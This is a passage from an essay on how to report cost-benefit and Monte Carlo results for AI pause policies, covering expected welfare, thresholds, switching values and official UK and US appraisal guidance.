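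Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agrees that limiting utility or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity, but argues that the result then depends on obscure details of how the modeler did it. The thin and fat columns of the table show that either economist can be right, depending on the distribution. In his published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concludes that there is no universal rule for when economists should apply benefit-cost analysis.

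### What a limit on utility changes

The benefits of AI can also make average welfare infinite in some models. With logarithmic utility, Jones's singularity has infinite welfare, so society should accept any extinction risk short of certainty, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. A single such draw in a Monte Carlo study would make the expected welfare of adopting AI infinite, whatever the other draws. Welfare can also be infinite without a singularity. If a modeler used Growiec and Prettner's lowest value for risk aversion, 0.7, in Jones's model with its effective discount rate of 2%, welfare would be infinite in every draw with lasting growth above 6.7%.

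With γ = 2, wellbeing has an upper limit and extinction counts as zero, so the average exists as long as the model discounts the future. The limit also makes the average easier to estimate. In the singularity case, the largest possible gain and the largest possible loss from staying away from AI add up to U₁, the welfare if society adopts AI and survives. If extinction risk is the only uncertain input, the standard error with 10,000 draws is therefore at most 0.5% of U₁, whatever the prior. That is much smaller than staying away's 9.1% lead when AI researchers' survey answers serve as the prior, so 10,000 draws would be ample.

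A limit on utility doesn't settle whether tiny probabilities should decide policy, which is a question of principle. The limit itself also rests on a judgment. Jones derives it from the value of an individual life. Doubling that value lowers the largest acceptable risk in the singularity case from 7.1% to 3.8%, and a tenfold increase lowers it to 0.8%. Weitzman suspects that the value of civilization is far higher than the usual value of a life. A modeler who agrees should rerun the study with higher values and report where the recommendation changes.

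## How to report a recommendation and its robustness

After running the simulations, a modeler has several figures for each policy and has to decide how to present them. Readers who see the share of draws first will probably take it for the recommendation, so it should come after expected welfare. A study of an AI pause could report its results in seven steps:

1. List the policies and the probability distributions. Describe each policy exactly ("halt for 12 months", not "halt") and say which inputs vary together. Treat value judgments, such as how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as separate cases.
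2. Give each policy's expected welfare in one unit, such as years of today's consumption, with the standard error of the differences between policies.
3. Name the policy with the highest expected welfare. If its lead is smaller than about two standard errors, run more draws first.
4. Give each policy's expected loss and the expected value of perfect information.
5. Give the share of draws, labeled as the share in which a policy would be best if the parameters were known. Next to it, give the policy's average gain over the next-best policy where it wins and its average loss where it does not.
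6. Say which parameter values would change the recommendation.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with other priors, including the ones that critics of the study would choose.

The list of policies comes first because every later figure depends on it. In the example where AI is either safe or dangerous, slowing down has the highest expected welfare until the modeler adds a pause for accurate safety tests to the list. Readers who can't see the list won't notice that such a pause is missing.

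If the modeler reports expected welfare as a gain over an existing policy, the report also needs to state that baseline. Bilcke and Beutels give an example with three treatments whose net benefits, compared with doing nothing, are €25,000, €40,000 and €45,000. Compared with the first treatment, the best one gains only €20,000. The choice of baseline doesn't change its €5,000 lead over the second-best treatment or any treatment's loss.

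### A complete table

Here are the results for continuing, slowing down and halting when AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The standard errors assume 10,000 draws.

| | Continue | Slow down | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare | 80 | 88 | 80 |
| Shortfall from the best policy's expected welfare (standard error) | 8 (0.18) | 0 | 8 (0.12) |
| Expected loss | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Share of draws | 50% | 0% | 50% |
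| Average gain over the next-best policy in draws it wins | 10 | wins none | 4 |
| Average loss in draws it does not win | 30 | 7 | 30 |
| Has the highest expected welfare if the probability of danger is | below 28% | 28% to 83% | above 83% |

The expected value of perfect information is 7, the expected loss of slowing down.

Modelers should also test the welfare figures. The welfare from slowing down would have to fall from 86 to 70 when AI is dangerous, or from 90 to 74 when AI is safe, before continuing and halting matched it. The recommendation therefore holds even if slowing down works a good deal worse than the modeler expects.

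The next table repeats the calculation with other probabilities of danger.

| Probability of danger | Continue | Slow down | Halt | Best policy | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92 | 89.2 | 74 | Continue | 6 |
| 50% | 80 | 88 | 80 | Slow down | 7 |
| 80% | 68 | 86.8 | 86 | Slow down | 5.2 |
| 90% | 64 | 86.4 | 88 | Halt | 3 |

An official who disagrees with the modeler can find her own probability of danger in this table and see what follows from it. Perfect information is worth the most, 8.3 units, when that probability is 28%, where continuing and slowing down have the same expected welfare. People whose probability is near 28% have the most to gain from safety tests, even though choosing the worse of those two policies would barely lower expected welfare.

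### Four sentences rewritten

A modeler who writes "Pausing is optimal in 30% of simulations" can claim only that a planner who knew the parameters would pause in 30% of the draws. Suppose pausing beats continuing by 18 units on average in those draws and falls short by 2 units on average in the rest. She should write: "Pausing has higher expected welfare than continuing, by 4 units. It is worse in 70% of draws, by 2 units on average, and better in 30%, by 18 units on average." If the average gain were only 3 units, continuing would have higher expected welfare by half a unit, but pausing would still be optimal in 30% of simulations.

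Jones could truthfully say that most scenarios favor spending, because the best safety budget is at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of his 10 million draws. With the units in his model corrected, a better version would be, "If the extinction risk is anywhere from 0% to 2%, spending nothing has the highest expected welfare. If it ranges up to 10%, the best budget is about 6% of GDP a year for ten years."

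A recommendation is robust if it stays the same when the prior changes. The modeler shouldn't call a result robust because it holds in 80% of draws, since that share is calculated under a single prior. Suppose continuing beats pausing by 5 units in 80% of draws and loses by 19 in the other 20%, where the extinction risk is high. Continuing has the higher expected welfare, but only by 0.2 units, and raising the probability of a high risk from 20% to 21% reverses the recommendation. The modeler should therefore write: "Continuing is ahead by 0.2 units, and pausing overtakes it if the probability of a high extinction risk is above 21%. We assumed 20%." She could call slowing down robust in the example with three policies, as long as she states the range from 28% to 83%.

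An accurate summary would be, "Slowing down has the highest expected welfare, 88 compared with 80 for either continuing or halting, although it would not be the best choice if we knew whether AI was safe." The claim that "slowing down is never optimal" is true only if we know whether AI is safe.

### Thresholds

Readers can compare a threshold, the level of risk at which the recommendation changes, with their own estimate of that risk. They can also use it with any prior to calculate the share of draws favoring a policy, but they can't recover the threshold from the share alone.

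Growiec and Prettner report thresholds instead of shares. They compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows 1.75% a year, with one where AI takes over economic decisions and growth is much faster. They calculate how late extinction would have to come for a planner to accept the technology if extinction were certain to follow. They also calculate the highest probability of extinction the planner would accept if it could happen only at the moment of the takeover.

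The table gives their answers for 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%. The last two columns use their formulas but with a year of life valued at six years of consumption, as in Jones.

| Risk aversion | Earliest acceptable extinction | Highest acceptable immediate risk | Earliest extinction, Jones's value of life | Highest immediate risk, Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 years | 45% | 34 years | 59% |
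| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% | 63 years | 16% |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.001% | 85 years | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner treat risk aversion of 1.5 as realistic and conclude that the planner would then accept almost no risk, at most 0.28% according to their table and summary (one passage prints 0.0028%). With their lowest risk aversion, 0.7, the planner would accept extinction after 20 years, or any immediate risk short of certainty.

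The 0.28% threshold depends heavily on the assumed value of life. The formulas reproduce the published thresholds if today's consumption is 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, the planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 16%. A study that reports a threshold should show how it changes with the other inputs, especially those people disagree about.

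The discount rate is another such input. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk, because she puts more weight on the consumption AI would bring later. Their table supports this when risk aversion is 1, where the highest acceptable risk is 88% at a discount rate of 0.2% and 34% at 5%. When risk aversion is 1.5, the patient planner accepts less risk than the impatient one, 0.08% compared with 0.28%. Wellbeing has an upper bound in that case, so faster growth mostly brings people close to it sooner, which matters less to a planner who cares a lot about the distant future.

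Readers who are unsure of the risk need to know which summary of their beliefs to compare with the threshold. When the risk is immediate and is the only uncertain input, as in Jones's model, the right summary is the mean. With Jones's value of life and risk aversion of 1.5, the mean of the AI researchers' survey answers, 16.2%, is almost exactly at the threshold, so the two policies are nearly tied. Someone who used the median, 5%, would conclude that developing AI was clearly better.

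The mean is the wrong summary for an extinction date. Suppose extinction is equally likely to come 50 or 500 years after the takeover. The planner should refuse to develop AI, because in the 50-year case she loses about 80 times as much welfare as faster growth is worth to her. Yet the mean date, 275 years, is later than the 196-year threshold, which seems to favor developing AI. A threshold for the probability of early extinction avoids this problem. Growiec and Prettner find that their baseline planner accepts up to about a 1.2% chance of extinction 50 years after the takeover, if the immediate risk is only 0.003%.

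### What official guidance requires

If a US agency imposed an AI pause by regulation, it would probably have to analyze the pause under Circular A-4, the government's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised the circular in 2023 but rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 version, agencies must do a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more. Where agencies can estimate probabilities, they must report expected values as well as ranges.

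The circular gives both the mean and the median as examples of expected values. When the two favor opposite policies, an agency could follow the circular, use the median, and recommend the policy with lower expected welfare. The agency should base its recommendation on the mean.

OMB's director also reinstated the 1992 version of Circular A-94, on federal programs, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). The circular's standard test of whether a program is worth its cost is the discounted value of its expected net benefits.

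Expected values and net benefits don't help much when nobody agrees on the probabilities. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls OMB's advice on such cases vague and suggests it may have been out of date even in 2003. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), Cordes, one of the eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still supports revising the circular. For now, an agency studying AI risk would have to design most of its own method for handling disputed probabilities.

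HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to comparing policies, is more useful on thresholds than on expected values. It asks officials for a central estimate, defined as the most likely value, and a range around it. They may sometimes use an expected value instead, but the guide warns that the probabilities are often subjective.

For AI, the most likely value can be as misleading as the share of draws. In the 97/99/79 example, the most likely value of continuing is 99, so an official comparing central estimates would continue, even though pausing has higher expected welfare. The guide partly guards against this by telling officials to consider rare, extreme outcomes, which it says confidence intervals often miss. It recommends techniques such as Monte Carlo analysis for proposals with high costs and high risks, but doesn't explain how to use the results to choose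 a policy.

HM Treasury requires a *switching value* for the preferred option, meaning the value of an input at which the option would stop being worthwhile. In its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project called Willow needs an initial investment of £2 million and has a net benefit of about £582,000. Analysts first test equipment costs 40% above the forecast, which still leaves a net benefit of £432,000. They then calculate that Willow breaks even if the initial investment rises to £2,582,000, which is 29% over budget.

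The same calculation for a pause would give the extinction risk at which pausing and continuing are equally good. A single switching value can make a recommendation look more robust than it is if other inputs are likely to be wrong at the same time, as growth and risk may be in AI models. In that case, the modeler should also vary these inputs together.

In health economics, Bilcke and Beutels favor choosing treatments by their average results. They advise analysts who treat some uncertainties as separate scenarios to repeat the whole analysis for each scenario, then report which treatment is best and how much is lost because of the remaining uncertainty.

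National guidelines are often less precise. Bilcke and Beutels note that the Belgian guidelines recommend a confidence interval around the ratio of extra cost to extra health. The guidelines don't mention that this interval makes sense only if the new treatment costs more and improves health in every draw. A study can therefore follow official guidance and still report a headline figure that isn't useful.

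### When officials want one number

An official with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting won't read a seven-row table and may ask for a single figure. The best one to give her is the recommended policy's lead in expected welfare over the next-best policy, which is 8 units for slowing down. A real study should express this lead in a familiar unit, such as months of the average person's consumption.

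The lead in expected welfare shows a policymaker which policy to choose and how much she would give up by taking the runner-up, perhaps because it is easier to get through the legislature. The share of draws favoring a policy shows neither. The value of perfect information is the right figure for deciding whether to pay for research, but it doesn't identify the best policy.

She may then ask how sure the modeler is. The modeler would do better to answer with the switching value closest to their own estimate than with the share, which only sounds like a level of confidence. For example, the modeler could say, "Slowing down is best unless the chance that AI is dangerous is below 28%, and we put it at 50%." She can ask other experts whether they think the chance could be below 28%.

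Readers can treat any single number as a pass mark. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "continued over-emphasis on benefit-cost ratios" among the problems the review set out to fix. The 2026 Green Book tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its benefits are less than, for example, twice its costs. It also says that no single measure is enough to judge value for money, partly because some effects have no price.

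Officials could misuse the lead in expected welfare in the same way, by requiring a pause to beat continuing by some minimum amount. That would repeat the bias toward existing treatments that Claxton criticized in health care.
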